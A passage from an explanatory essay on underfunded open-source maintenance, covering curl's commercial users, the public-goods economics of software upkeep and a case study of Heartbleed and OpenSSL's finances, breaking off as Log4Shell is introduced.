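# Underfunded open-source maintenance, from Heartbleed to the xz backdoor, and what it implies for shared AI safety work

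## Open-source infrastructure and the underfunding claim

Open-source software is software whose source code (the text that programmers write and edit) anyone may inspect, use, change and redistribute under its licence. The Linux operating system and the LibreOffice suite are well-known examples. Projects usually start small. *Invisible Labor* (Lange, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person or group writes a program they would like to exist and puts it online, and other programmers then write changes and ask for them to be added to the shared version. A maintainer reviews these changes, fixes faults and publishes releases. Some maintainers are salaried staff of technology companies and some live on grants or support contracts, but many are volunteers.

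Much open-source code now serves as infrastructure. Geiger, Howard and Irani (2021), in *The Labor of Maintaining and Scaling Free and Open-Source Software Projects*, point out that many of the most successful projects are programming languages, servers, software libraries and other things that ordinary users never open. Companies, governments and non-profits rely on them, so a single fault can affect many organizations at once. One explanation has become common after several serious failures: everyone gains from maintaining the code, but no single user gains enough to pay for it, so too little maintenance gets done. In an influential version of this argument, *Roads and Bridges* (Eghbal, 2016) claims that unpaid volunteers build and maintain almost all public code and that the strain exposes everyone to security breaches. "Almost all" is too sweeping for the biggest projects, where paid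 roles and formal foundations are increasingly normal, according to research that Geiger and colleagues cite. The explanation also matters to AI safety researchers, because they share many of their tools and tests on the same terms.

### How a small library gets into thousands of products

A dependency is software that another program needs in order to work. For example, a programmer whose app has to fetch a file from the internet will rarely write the fetching code, because a published library (a package of ready-made functions) already does it well. That library may need other libraries, so a finished product can contain hundreds of components, many of which its makers didn't choose and some of which they have never heard of.

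Open-source licences remove almost every obstacle to building the software into a commercial product. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006), the standard list of criteria, requires a licence to let anyone sell or give away the software as part of a larger product without paying a royalty. The licence must also allow modified versions, and it may not exclude any person or field of use, including business. Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights without signing anything further. A manufacturer therefore doesn't need to contact the developers, who have no list of their users.

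Curl is a tool for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and is still a lead developer. Its library, libcurl, runs in phones, televisions, printers and game consoles. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. In *car brands running curl*, Stenberg (2025) counted 47 car brands whose documentation or dashboard screens mention it. Far fewer firms decided to use curl. Stenberg guessed that about 15 companies make those cars and that they may buy their software from as few as seven suppliers. He wrote that none of these firms sponsored curl or paid for support. Mercedes-Benz staff objected in the comments that their company had given money in an earlier sponsorship round, though one of its engineers called the monthly sum very small. Apple has shipped curl with its desktop system since 2001,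 and Stenberg (2026) reports that in those twenty-five years it has not sponsored the project or had a support contract, and has hardly been in contact.

Repairs have to pass down the same chain. In 2026 IT staff at a large American power company found an outdated libcurl file on their Windows machines and asked the curl developers to update it. The developers could not, because thousands of Windows programs use libcurl, many install their own copy, and only whoever built a particular copy can safely replace it. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an essay for the Association for Computing Machinery that describes the general problem: in an application made of many open-source components, each component needs its own patch and release, in sequence. Products containing the old copy can therefore stay exposed even when a maintainer repairs a flaw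 promptly.

The lack of a contract tends to come up only when something has gone wrong. In January 2022 the insurer MetLife wrote to Stenberg as a "key partner" and wanted answers within 24 hours about Log4j, a library that none of his code has used. As Stenberg (2022) recounts in *LogJ4 Security Inquiry*, he offered to reply in detail once they had a support contract, and the company asked whether he meant that it was not a customer. Three years later another Fortune 500 firm sent him a questionnaire about a version of libcurl more than two and a half years old. It needed the answers for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers responsible for knowing what is in their products. In *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Request*, Stenberg (2025) says he again offered to answer once there was a support contract.

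### What maintainers do

Maintenance is the work that keeps existing software usable and safe. Maintainers review changes that other people propose, deciding whether each one is correct and worth keeping for years. They triage incoming reports, checking which are real and deciding which to fix first. They also make the repairs, release them to users, and do the tedious work of compatibility, which is making sure that programs written for the old version still run on the new one. Geiger and colleagues interviewed 37 maintainers and found that they also do a good deal of organisational work, such as setting rules and holding a community of contributors together. Helping a user can be a pleasure when a project is young, but with millions of users the requests become what Geiger and colleagues call "an overwhelming flood of demands".

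Reports of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker can use, take the most labour. For each one, Stenberg verifies the claim, judges its severity, writes a patch, works out when the flaw entered the code, writes a public advisory and discusses all of it with the person who reported it and the rest of the team. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one such report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Many reports reveal no new vulnerability. The team behind PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, published 15 CVEs (numbered public listings of vulnerabilities) between the start of July and late October 2026. Over the same months, it worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening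 PHP Security* (2026).

All this work competes with new features for maintainers' time. The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *What the bliss taught us* that within days they were reviewing feature proposals that had been waiting and working on neglected parts of the code.

Customers notice features, but repairing a fault leaves the product looking the same, and preventing one through careful review leaves no trace. Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami (2024), in *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software*, cite research in which software firms treat security as a cost and not as a feature. Volunteers who hope public work will lead to a job face a similar bias. GitHub, the main website for hosting open-source projects, tracks code contributions, and Lange and colleagues point out that mentoring newcomers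 or moderating a forum earns little credit there or anywhere else.

### Public goods and free riding

Open-source software is what economists call a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Free riding means benefiting from a shared good while leaving its cost to others.

If a street lamp on a private lane with ten houses costs 300 euros a year to run and is worth 60 euros a year to each household, the households together gain twice what they spend. But no household will pay 300 euros for a benefit of 60, and each does best if the other nine cover the bill, since the lamp lights everyone's path either way. Unless the neighbours find a way to share the cost, the lamp may stay off.

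Open-source code closely fits the definition of a public good, because one more download takes nothing from other users and the licence doesn't allow anyone to be excluded. But when a maintainer spends an hour on one firm's questionnaire, that hour is lost to every other user. Ruohonen and colleagues connect the lack of investment with the older idea of the "tragedy of the commons", though they note that scholars contest it.

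Maintainers can also sell things that are not public goods. Stenberg and his colleagues sell support contracts for curl and tell paying customers about serious flaws before disclosing them publicly. This income lets some of them work on the project full time. During the July pause, they kept supporting those customers but nobody else. This might have given worried firms a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may equally not have noticed the pause, since many firms do not know that their products contain libcurl. One month at one project is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

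Funding varies widely across open source. According to Zorz's article, the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j and many other widely used projects, took in about $2.4 million.

### The claim in three steps

When people blame a particular disaster on underfunding, they usually run three statements together:

1. Very many people and firms use the software, while its upkeep earns little or nothing.
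2. The resulting shortage of labour let a flaw in, or left it unfound or unrepaired.
3. More money would probably have prevented the harm.

The first statement is the easiest to document, but it isn't enough on its own. The curl project fits much of it, with billions of installations and very few paying users, yet from October 2023 until October 2026 its developers published no vulnerability that they rated above medium. Stenberg attributes this to decades of relentless checking. Many small projects with a single unpaid maintainer have never harmed anyone, and programmers on full salaries also write dangerous flaws. Most of the famous failures involved low pay, but those cases alone can't show whether low pay caused them. Step 2 needs more specific evidence, such as a faulty change that no second person had time to read, or a warning that went unanswered because the only people able to act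 on it were busy.

Step 3 is harder still, because the money has to buy whatever was missing. Eghbal's own report says that money alone will not fix the problem. The PHP Foundation blames the slow repair of a critical flaw on both a lack of resources and a security team that worked by consensus and could not choose between imperfect solutions. Paying more people would have eased the lack of resources, but it would not obviously have changed how the team made decisions. Few people know PHP's internals well enough to be worth hiring for the job.

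Serious bugs can also attract funding. Stenberg admits to envying projects that once shipped "a horrible bug", because the bug brought some of them funding and full-time engineers. If this happens, simply comparing well-funded projects with poorly funded ones could make funding look useless or even harmful.

Most of the argument rests on four cases. Heartbleed (2014) was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that two-thirds of websites relied on while its maintainers struggled to find time and money for it. Log4Shell (2021) was a flaw in Log4j, which Java programs use to record their own activity, and it could give an attacker full control of a server. The xz backdoor (2024) was deliberate. Someone spent years winning the trust of an overworked maintainer, then planted a hidden way into other people's machines in a data-compression tool. In October 2026 the PHP project fixed two flaws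 that allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network. A PHP developer had seen the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024.

Histories like these can establish what the maintainers knew, when they knew it and what else took up their time, which is what step 2 needs. They cannot show how often neglect leads to harm, because people write histories of the projects where it did.

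Surveys and repository data cover many projects at once and bear mainly on step 1, though small choices of method change the results. In a survey by Tidelift, a company that sells support for open-source software, 60% of maintainers called themselves unpaid hobbyists (*Despite increasing demands most maintainers still don't get paid for their work*). The unpaid share fell to 47% on a question that let maintainers select several sources of income. Another common measure is the "truck factor", the smallest number of people whose sudden departure would derail a project. Lange and colleagues cite a sample in which 57% of projects had a truck factor of one. The truck factor measures how few people hold the knowledge, so a project with well-paid maintainers can score just as badly. Vulnerability counts are a worse sign of neglect, because they rise when more people look for vulnerabilities. The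 curl project, for example, was already setting records for published CVEs in the spring of 2026, when reports were arriving faster than ever and its maintainers were working longer hours than before.

The useful evidence for step 3 is an estimate of what would have happened without the funding. A funding programme's accounts are a start, since they list what the money paid for. Comparing funded projects with similar unfunded ones gives a better estimate, if the two groups really are similar. But funders do not choose projects at random. Ruohonen and colleagues examined 68 grants from two bodies that fund open-source security and found that neither security nor the survival of the projects could fully explain the choices. Funded projects may therefore differ from the rest in ways that also affect how safe they are.

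## What economic theory predicts about shared software

The ten households on the private lane choose only whether to light a lamp, but software upkeep comes in degrees. A project can get one hour of repairs a week or a hundred, so the economic problem is how much upkeep users would want in total, and how much they will pay for when each decides alone.

### The efficient amount

Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer to the first half of that problem in 1954. An extra loaf of bread is worth baking if one buyer values it above its cost, but an extra hour of upkeep benefits every user at once, so its cost has to be compared with the sum of what all users would pay for it. Upkeep is at its efficient level when that sum equals the cost of the last hour. Theodore Bergstrom's lecture notes, *Public Goods and Private Goods*, derive this "Samuelson condition" for two flatmates choosing the size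 of their flat. A larger flat can leave both better off if together they would pay more than the rent on another square foot, and a smaller one can if they would pay less.

Applying the condition requires knowing what upkeep is worth to each user, and users have a reason to hide it. Unlike a shopper who goes without bread after pretending not to want it, a firm that pretends not to need an encryption library still gets to use it. In a passage reproduced in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), Samuelson wrote that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about how much they want a shared good. He concluded that no decentralised system of prices could determine the best level.

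### What users pay for when each decides alone

The usual model of voluntary payment comes from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). Each person divides their income between private spending and a contribution to the shared good, taking everyone else's contributions as given, and everyone benefits from the total. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no one would gain by changing only their own contribution.

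Suppose that spending G euros a year on a software project's upkeep gives user i a yearly benefit of b_i · ln(G) euros, where ln is the natural logarithm, and that each user pays for its own contribution to G. Returns diminish, because each doubling of upkeep adds the same benefit (about 0.69 times b_i). One more euro of upkeep is worth b_i / G to this user, so the user gains by contributing while G is below b_i and pays nothing once others have taken G past b_i. In equilibrium, G equals the largest single b_i. Under the Samuelson condition, b_i / G must instead sum to one euro over all users, so the efficient G is the sum of all the b_i.

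With 1,000 users who each have a b of 400, the equilibrium is 400 euros of upkeep and the efficient level is 400,000. The model doesn't determine who pays the 400 euros. One user might pay all of it, or each might pay 40 cents. If each of them paid 400 euros instead, each would get about 2,760 euros of extra benefit and come out about 2,360 euros ahead. But any one user could then stop paying, save 400 euros, and lose only about 40 cents of benefit. This is true of every user, so the arrangement won't last without a contract or some other way to enforce it. With 10,000 users, equilibrium upkeep would still be only 400 euros, while the efficient level would rise to four million.

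Suppose that one of the 1,000 users has a b of 50,000, perhaps a cloud company that runs the library on all its machines. Equilibrium upkeep rises to 50,000 euros, and the large user pays all of it. The efficient level is 449,600 euros, so the project still gets only about a ninth of what its users would jointly want. Another euro of upkeep would bring the whole group about nine euros of benefit, but the large user would get only one euro of that and so has no reason to pay more.

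The prediction of a shortfall is much more reliable than its exact size, which depends on the curve. In an example from Bergstrom's notes that uses a square root instead of the logarithm, two people together should buy one unit of the shared good, but one of them choosing alone would buy a quarter of a unit. With the logarithm, that person would buy half a unit.

*Guarding the Commons* summarises Mancur Olson's general argument about free riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In the same book, Olson made an exception for "privileged" groups, in which at least one member gains enough from a good to provide it even while bearing the whole cost. The smaller members then free-ride on the largest. On this view, a library with ten users, one of them very large, may be better maintained than one used in a million small products. The main users of AI safety tools include a few very large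 laboratories, so they might form a privileged group.

A large company does not necessarily have a large b, however. In the example, b measures what more upkeep is worth to a company, which can be small even when the software is vital. A firm whose products would fail without a library may still see no gain in paying for its upkeep if volunteers already maintain it well enough, or if the firm thinks they do. This may explain why Apple has shipped curl for twenty-five years without sponsoring it.

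### How a grant can displace private payments

Suppose a foundation gives 30,000 euros to the project with the large user. The large user still wants 50,000 euros of upkeep in total, so it cuts its own payment to 20,000. Total upkeep doesn't change, and the grant in effect saves the cloud company 30,000 euros. The same grant to the project with 1,000 equal users displaces at most 400 euros of users' payments, because hardly anyone was paying.

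| Outside support | Total upkeep, 1,000 equal users | Total upkeep, one large user | Paid by the large user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Grant of 30,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Grant of 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Grant of 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| One euro added for each euro users pay | 800 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The foundation's accounts would look equally good in both projects, since the 30,000 euros paid for repairs in each. They would not show that the cloud company had reassigned its engineers.

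Displacement is exactly one for one here because the amount of upkeep a user wants doesn't depend on how rich it is. In the more general 1986 model, an outside grant leaves contributors with more money to spare, and they spend some of it on the shared good, so the total rises a little. But if the money comes from a fixed tax on people who already give, their giving falls by the full amount of the tax, a result that Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list among the model's best-known surprises. Ley (1996), in a survey also called *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, explains that this holds only while nobody loses more than they were already contributing. An industry fund that collects dues from firms already employing maintainers could have the same effect, since each firm might recover its dues by cutting its engineers' hours.

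It also depends on people caring only about the total. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) mention two exceptions. Some people get satisfaction from giving (economists call this a "warm glow"), and some benefit more from their own contribution than from anyone else's. Both are plausible in open source. A volunteer who enjoys the work may carry on after a grant arrives, and a firm that needs a particular repair will not see a grant for something else as a substitute.

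The last row of the table describes a matching grant, which, unlike a plain grant, lowers the price of upkeep. If the funder adds one euro for each euro the large user pays, the user again spends 50,000 euros but gets 100,000 euros of upkeep. The funder also spends 50,000 euros, and a plain grant of that size would have changed nothing. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, report a more general proof that small matching grants leave everyone better off when all users contribute, and sometimes when only a few do.

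### Sum of efforts, weakest effort, best effort

The example so far treats upkeep as a single fund. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) models how individual efforts combine into security. Each person gains a value v if the system works, and each unit of effort costs them c. In the model's three cases, the chance that the system works depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the lowest effort, or the highest. Varian illustrates these with the defence of a city. A wall's strength may depend on the combined work of all its builders, attackers may climb over the wall at its lowest point, or the city may have several walls of which only the highest matters.

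When the outcome depends on everyone's combined effort, the person with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. An enthusiast who knows the code and likes working on it may have such a low cost that their ratio is higher than a bank's, even though the bank has far more to lose. An unpaid hobbyist can therefore end up maintaining a library for banks without anyone behaving irrationally. If the bank has the higher ratio, it may assign its own engineers, who need months to learn the code, when paying the existing maintainer would be cheaper for everyone. Varian shows that efficiency requires the person with the lowest cost to do the work, whoever benefits most.

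In the weakest-effort case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person, so the lowest ratio of value to cost determines how secure the system is. If everyone is identical, free riding causes no shortfall, at least in the best equilibrium, because slacking immediately harms the person who slacks. When people differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost or very little to lose, which makes the system less reliable. A larger group makes the system more reliable if efforts add up.

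The best-effort case has the same equilibrium as the sum: one person does the work and everyone else relies on it.

Most open-source tasks fit fairly clearly into one of these cases, though Varian did not sort them himself. Testing, searching for bugs and working through a backlog of reports depend on the sum of everyone's effort, since twice the hours get roughly twice as much done. Writing the patch for a known flaw depends on the best effort, because one correct patch is enough. Protecting the accounts that can publish a release depends on the weakest effort, because an attacker needs only one maintainer's stolen password. So does the security of a product built from hundreds of dependencies. A careful team behind one component can't make up for the neglect of another, so funding the best-known projects would do little to fix this weakness.

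Varian also added an attacker to the model. The outcome depends on the difference between the defender's effort to keep the system working and the attacker's effort to break it. If the defender's cost is lower relative to the value at stake, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's relative cost is lower, the defender has to work as hard as possible and the attacker keeps attacking. In open source, the value to an attacker grows with the number of machines that run the code, while a volunteer maintainer's own stake hardly changes, so popularity alone can give the attacker the advantage.

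### Why people contribute anyway

Taken literally, the 1986 model implies that open source could hardly exist in its current form. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) proved that the fraction of people who contribute in the model shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Andreoni treated this as a fault in the model, because it doesn't match even the broadest facts about charity, and concluded that people must have other motives for giving. Thousands of programmers give away their code, which suggests that they have other motives too.

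Johnson's 1999 model of open source, described in a footnote to Lerner and Tirole's *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), stays closest to private provision. In the model, every programmer in a community could use the same piece of software. Each knows what it would be worth to them and what it would cost them to write, but doesn't know this about the others. Some will find it worth writing alone, so software gets written without payment or altruism. But having more programmers does not necessarily make this more likely, because each has more reason to wait for somebody else to write it.

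A simpler game with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a repair is worth 100 to every programmer and costs 50 to whoever makes it. With two programmers, there is an equilibrium in which each makes the repair with a probability of one half, and the bug survives a quarter of the time. With ten, each makes the repair only about 7% of the time, and the bug survives 46% of the time. There are also equilibria in which one known person always makes the repair, which is one advantage of having a named maintainer. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, makes the related argument that assigning extra people to a task any of them could do can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others. For example, two reviewers may each assume the other has read a change carefully.

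Lerner and Tirole put more weight on personal rewards. Some are immediate: a system administrator who fixes a bug may be doing the job they are paid for, and an interesting project can be more fun than routine work. Others come later, as job offers, access to investors or the respect of other programmers. They group these later rewards as a "signaling incentive", meaning a reason to display talent. This incentive is stronger when the people a programmer wants to impress can see the work, when effort strongly affects the result, and when the result reveals talent. Open source meets all three conditions well because outsiders can read the code and see who wrote it.

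The evidence in Lerner and Tirole's paper is four case studies: Apache (a web server), Linux, Perl (a programming language) and Sendmail (a mail program). Every project except Linux began with a founder trying to solve a problem at work. Companies such as IBM later hired many Apache contributors. Lerner and Tirole warn that these are a small sample of successes, so the cases can show that the motives exist but not how often those motives fail to produce anything.

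Firms have similar reasons to take part. Maurer and Scotchmer (2006), in *Open Source Software*, cite a survey of companies that put Linux inside electronic devices. About 61% of the hardware firms released code so that others would keep doing the same, and 60% did so because other participants would find and fix bugs. Such firms make their money from the device, so they lose little by sharing the software. Sharing fixes also saves them work, because once the maintainers accept a fix, the firm no longer has to reapply it to every new release.

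Other economists have added motives that weaken the free-rider prediction further. Bessen (2008), in *Open Source Software*, argues that no standard product can meet every need when software is complex, and that open source lets users build the versions they want. Athey and Ellison (2012) model programmers who publish their own work because they have benefited from other people's.

### Why these motives favour new code

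Most of these rewards are weaker for upkeep. Lerner and Tirole expect signalling incentives to be strong in operating systems and programming languages, because the audience is other programmers. They expect weaker incentives in technical support and backward compatibility. A maintainer who spends an afternoon working out that a bug report is wrong has nothing to show an employer, even if it took great skill.

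Lerner and Tirole also note that programmers join a project most readily at an early stage, when hard problems are still open and contributors can expect a large future audience. As a project matures, more of the remaining work is dull. Perl's supporters set up an institute partly to get less glamorous jobs such as documentation done, but the institute failed. Lerner and Tirole caution that personalities may explain the failure better than economics does.

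Private need stops motivating work for a different reason. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that a user will write code only if the cost is below that user's own benefit, even when the benefit to everyone is many times the cost. Once a firm's own bug is fixed, it has what it needed, and sorting through strangers' bug reports rarely benefits any single firm enough to be worth doing. The fix can even add to the shared burden, because once the maintainers accept it they have to keep it working, while the firm is free to leave.

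Security work offers one highly visible reward, credit for discovering a serious vulnerability. That credit goes to the person who reports the flaw, while the maintainer has to check and repair it. In 2002, Lerner and Tirole cited an estimate that five people report errors for every one who contributes code. Sacks (2021), in *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods*, models shared goods whose contributors gain private benefits, such as status, and finds that these benefits reduce free riding but can lead to too much of the good. A software project could plausibly end up with more features than anyone needs and too few people to maintain them.

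### Code is not used up, but attention is

Nadia Eghbal took this further in her later book *Working in Public* (2020). Eghbal argues that code is a public good but maintainers' attention is not, and that economists and programmers had been treating the two as one. People who ask questions, report bugs or propose changes all draw on the same limited supply of attention. Eghbal calls a contribution "extractive" when the effort maintainers spend reviewing it outweighs the benefit to the project. Even well-meant contributions can be extractive, and a project can suffer from having too many contributions as well as too few.

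Suppose a maintainer has 500 hours a year, one user in a thousand sends a request each year, and each request takes half an hour. With 100,000 users, requests take up 50 hours. With a million users, they take up all 500 and leave no time for repairs. Once the maintainer's attention is included, repair work falls as the number of users grows, instead of staying flat as upkeep does in the simple model.

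Eghbal's argument also changes which remedies make sense. Anyone willing to pay can ease a shortage of money. But if the shortage is of attention from the few people who understand the code, a project may gain more from limiting who can make demands on it, or from training a second reviewer, although training takes up the first reviewer's time too. The two shortages overlap, because money can free a maintainer from another job.

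### Predictions to check

Some familiar facts can't decide between these theories. In the figures that Lerner and Tirole cite, a tenth of the contributors wrote 72% of the code, which is what both free riding and competition for reputation would produce. Commercial programmers' output is also very uneven. More useful predictions are these:

1. Paid upkeep should follow the largest single stake in a project more closely than the number of users. The worst-kept projects should be those that are inside a great many products but matter a lot to no particular firm. If paid maintenance rises steadily with downloads, the private-provision model is wrong about software.
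2. Within one project, new features should arrive more readily than review, triage and compatibility work. A general shortage of labour would hold back both.
3. Grants should add most where nobody was paying before. Where one company already employs the maintainers, that company's contributions should fall after the grant.
4. Extra hours should shrink backlogs and uncover more bugs. They should do much less about a stolen password or a neglected dependency elsewhere in the product, unless the money reaches that particular weak point.
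5. Maintainers' workload should grow with the number of users even when the code barely changes, and funding should bring little relief if nobody else is able to review the work.
6. Deliberate attackers should favour widely used projects whose maintainers have little time to spare. Accidental flaws should be less selective, and well-paid teams should produce them too.

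## Heartbleed and Log4Shell: accidental flaws in volunteer-run code

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were both accidents. In each case, a programmer wrote a feature that looked useful, the project's maintainers approved it, and it was in products worldwide before anyone reported the danger. The two flaws are therefore a good test of the claim that a shortage of paid labour lets dangerous mistakes through, and of the prediction that shared projects get new features more readily than careful review.

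### How Heartbleed worked

OpenSSL dates from 1998. Web servers use it for TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and "https" sites. At the end of 2011, the project added the Heartbeat Extension, a small feature that lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One computer sends a short message, and the other sends the same message back.

According to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, a heartbeat request contains a one-byte type code, a two-byte number giving the message's length, the message itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. A client might send "bird" and correctly give its length as 4. The server holds the request in memory and builds its reply by copying four bytes, starting at the "b".

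OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the length of the message it had received. An attacker could use this as follows:

1. The attacker sends a message of a single byte but gives its length as 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes.
2. The server starts copying at that byte and continues for 65,535 bytes, or about 64 kilobytes.
3. Almost everything it copies is unrelated data that happens to be next to the request in the server's memory.
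4. The server sends all of this back, and the attacker can repeat the request as often as they like.

Depending on luck, the returned data could be useless or could include passwords or the site's private key, the secret number a site uses to prove its identity. After the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare reported that outsiders had extracted private keys within hours. According to Communications of the ACM, one researcher needed 2.5 million requests and another only 100,000. The fix was a simple check that discards any request whose stated length exceeds the actual length of its message.

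The flawed code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Codenomicon, a security consulting firm, found the flaw independently on 2 April. The OpenSSL developers published a fixed version on 7 April, a little over two years after the flawed release.

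Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Heartbleed affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. The upper figure assumes that every site with the Heartbeat extension and an affected type of server had been vulnerable. The lower one counts only sites that also supported newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as Heartbeat. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable. Codenomicon suggested that 66% of encrypted websites were vulnerable, based on the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, two web servers that use OpenSSL. Durumeric and colleagues consider this a likely overestimate, since some sites ran older versions of OpenSSL or had removed the extension.

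The harm from Heartbleed is harder to measure. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attack before the disclosure, although their records didn't cover the whole two years. The first attempt came less than 22 hours after the disclosure. The thefts they could document were small. Twelve customers of the bitcoin exchange BTCJam lost about $6,500, which the exchange repaid.

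Much of the remaining risk depended on people outside the project, so more money for OpenSSL's developers would not have removed it. The 500 most popular sites had all installed the repair within two days, but 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. A site whose key might have leaked also needed a new one. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates (the documents that vouch for a site's key) in the following month, and 14% of those that did kept the old key, so they gained nothing. In an experiment, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to half of the network operators responsible for vulnerable systems nine days before the other half. Eight days after the first letters, 39.5% of the operators who had received one had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the rest.

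### OpenSSL's income before 2014

Steve Marquess handled the business side of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for the project. Soon after Heartbleed was disclosed, he wrote in a blog post, reproduced by Zeus News, that donations came to about $2,000 a year and that total revenue, mostly from commercial contracts, had never exceeded $1 million in any of the foundation's five years.

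Many retellings confuse OpenSSL's donations with its total budget. Kamp, in *Quality Software Costs Money*, treated the $2,000 in donations as the whole budget for maintaining the code and calculated that it would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time. CoinDesk's *OpenSSL Software Foundation Now Accepts Bitcoin Donations* wrongly reported that donations supplied much of the project's annual budget, which it put at under $1 million. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014) kept the figures separate and counted 11 developers, one of whom the foundation employed full-time.

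A project with only $2,000 a year can't pay anybody to review code. OpenSSL had more than that, so what its customers paid for also matters. Marquess charged $250 an hour for the developers' time. Some customers wanted new features, such as support for a newer version of TLS, or faster code for particular hardware. Others wanted help with their own modified copies, or a support contract. Marquess wrote that, with very few exceptions, the contracts did not pay for managing releases, reviewing code or improving security.

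Some of the paid work took labour away from upkeep. For a decade, several agencies of the US Department of Defense paid to have versions of OpenSSL certified under FIPS 140-2, a government standard for encryption products. Marquess thought this did nothing for the software's quality, arguably made the code worse and took up scarce developers' time. This is the pattern to expect from Maurer and Scotchmer's argument about private need, since each customer paid for what it needed and none needed to pay for a review for everyone else.

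OpenSSL was short of qualified people as well as money. When Marquess wrote the post, the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was working on, because the few developers who could do the work put their day jobs, their families and OpenSSL itself first. Stephen Henson, the only developer without an outside job, had once earned less than a fifth of what Marquess made as an ordinary defence consultant. By 2014 the contracts had narrowed that gap, but Henson still turned down paid work that would have meant neglecting OpenSSL.

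Marquess wanted at least six full-time developers. Few programmers will leave a permanent job for a few months of contract work, even at a good hourly rate, so steady salaries might have attracted people whom contracts could not. But he expected OpenSSL to remain short-staffed whatever happened, because programmers with the necessary skill and nerve are rare and their employers try hard to keep them.

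The publicity brought in about 200 donations in a week, mostly of $5 or $10, for a total of about $9,000. At the foundation's own rate, that would pay for 36 hours of work. Within weeks, companies including Google and Amazon pledged more than $3 million to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a new fund for neglected projects.

### Did underfunding cause Heartbleed?

OpenSSL clearly fits the first step of the underfunding claim, that very many people use the software while its upkeep earns little. The second step, that a shortage of labour let the flaw in or kept it from being found, is less certain than most accounts suggest. The programmer who wrote the Heartbeat code had a good record and had co-written the technical standard behind it. The OpenSSL team also reviewed the code and saw no problem.

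Many people outside the project could have caught it too. Marquess pointed out that large companies and government agencies used OpenSSL and had the staff to check it. Academic researchers had studied the code closely for years, and finding a flaw this serious would have made any of them better known. Marquess thought the real mystery was "why it hasn't happened more often". He told Communications of the ACM that public code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. Each organisation could also reasonably have assumed that somebody else had looked, which is the problem Cheng describes with giving several people the same check.

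Durumeric and colleagues write that a code review would probably have uncovered the flaw. Marquess says the team did review the code. They may both be right, because there are different kinds of review. A busy colleague mostly checks that a feature does what its author intended, which Heartbeat did, while a security reviewer asks what happens if the sender lies. OpenSSL is written mainly in C, which doesn't check lengths automatically, so a missing length check is one of the first things a security reviewer would look for.

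The flaw's discovery gives this some support. Two companies with paid security staff found it independently, 12 days apart, which suggests that it wasn't especially hard for someone examining that part of the code to spot. Google also behaved much like the large user in the private-provision model. But it had no obligation to look in 2012, when the code was new and few servers ran it.

One objection is that well-paid programmers make the same sort of mistake. Marquess's example was "goto fail", a flaw in Apple's TLS code that Apple repaired in February 2014. A duplicated line made iPhones and Macs skip part of the check on a server's identity. Apple could have afforded a second reviewer, so the flaw shows that salaries don't guarantee careful review. But a single case can't show whether rich companies make fewer such mistakes.

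OpenSSL could also have protected nearly every website by leaving Heartbeat off by default, even if nobody had found the missing check. Heartbeat's designers wanted it mainly for DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that don't keep track of whether the other side is still present. Ordinary websites didn't need it. OpenSSL enabled it by default anyway, and administrators could remove it only by rebuilding the library from its source code.

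Funding someone to try to break new code before its release would probably have prevented Heartbleed. Extra contracts of the kind OpenSSL already had would have made little difference, and might have made things worse by taking up more of the developers' time.

### How Log4Shell worked

A logging library such as Log4j records what a program does so that its operators can later find out what went wrong. When a login fails, for example, the program may pass Log4j a line of text containing the time and the username somebody typed. If a line contained a specially marked placeholder, Log4j looked up the value it referred to, such as the version of Java in use, and wrote that value into the log.

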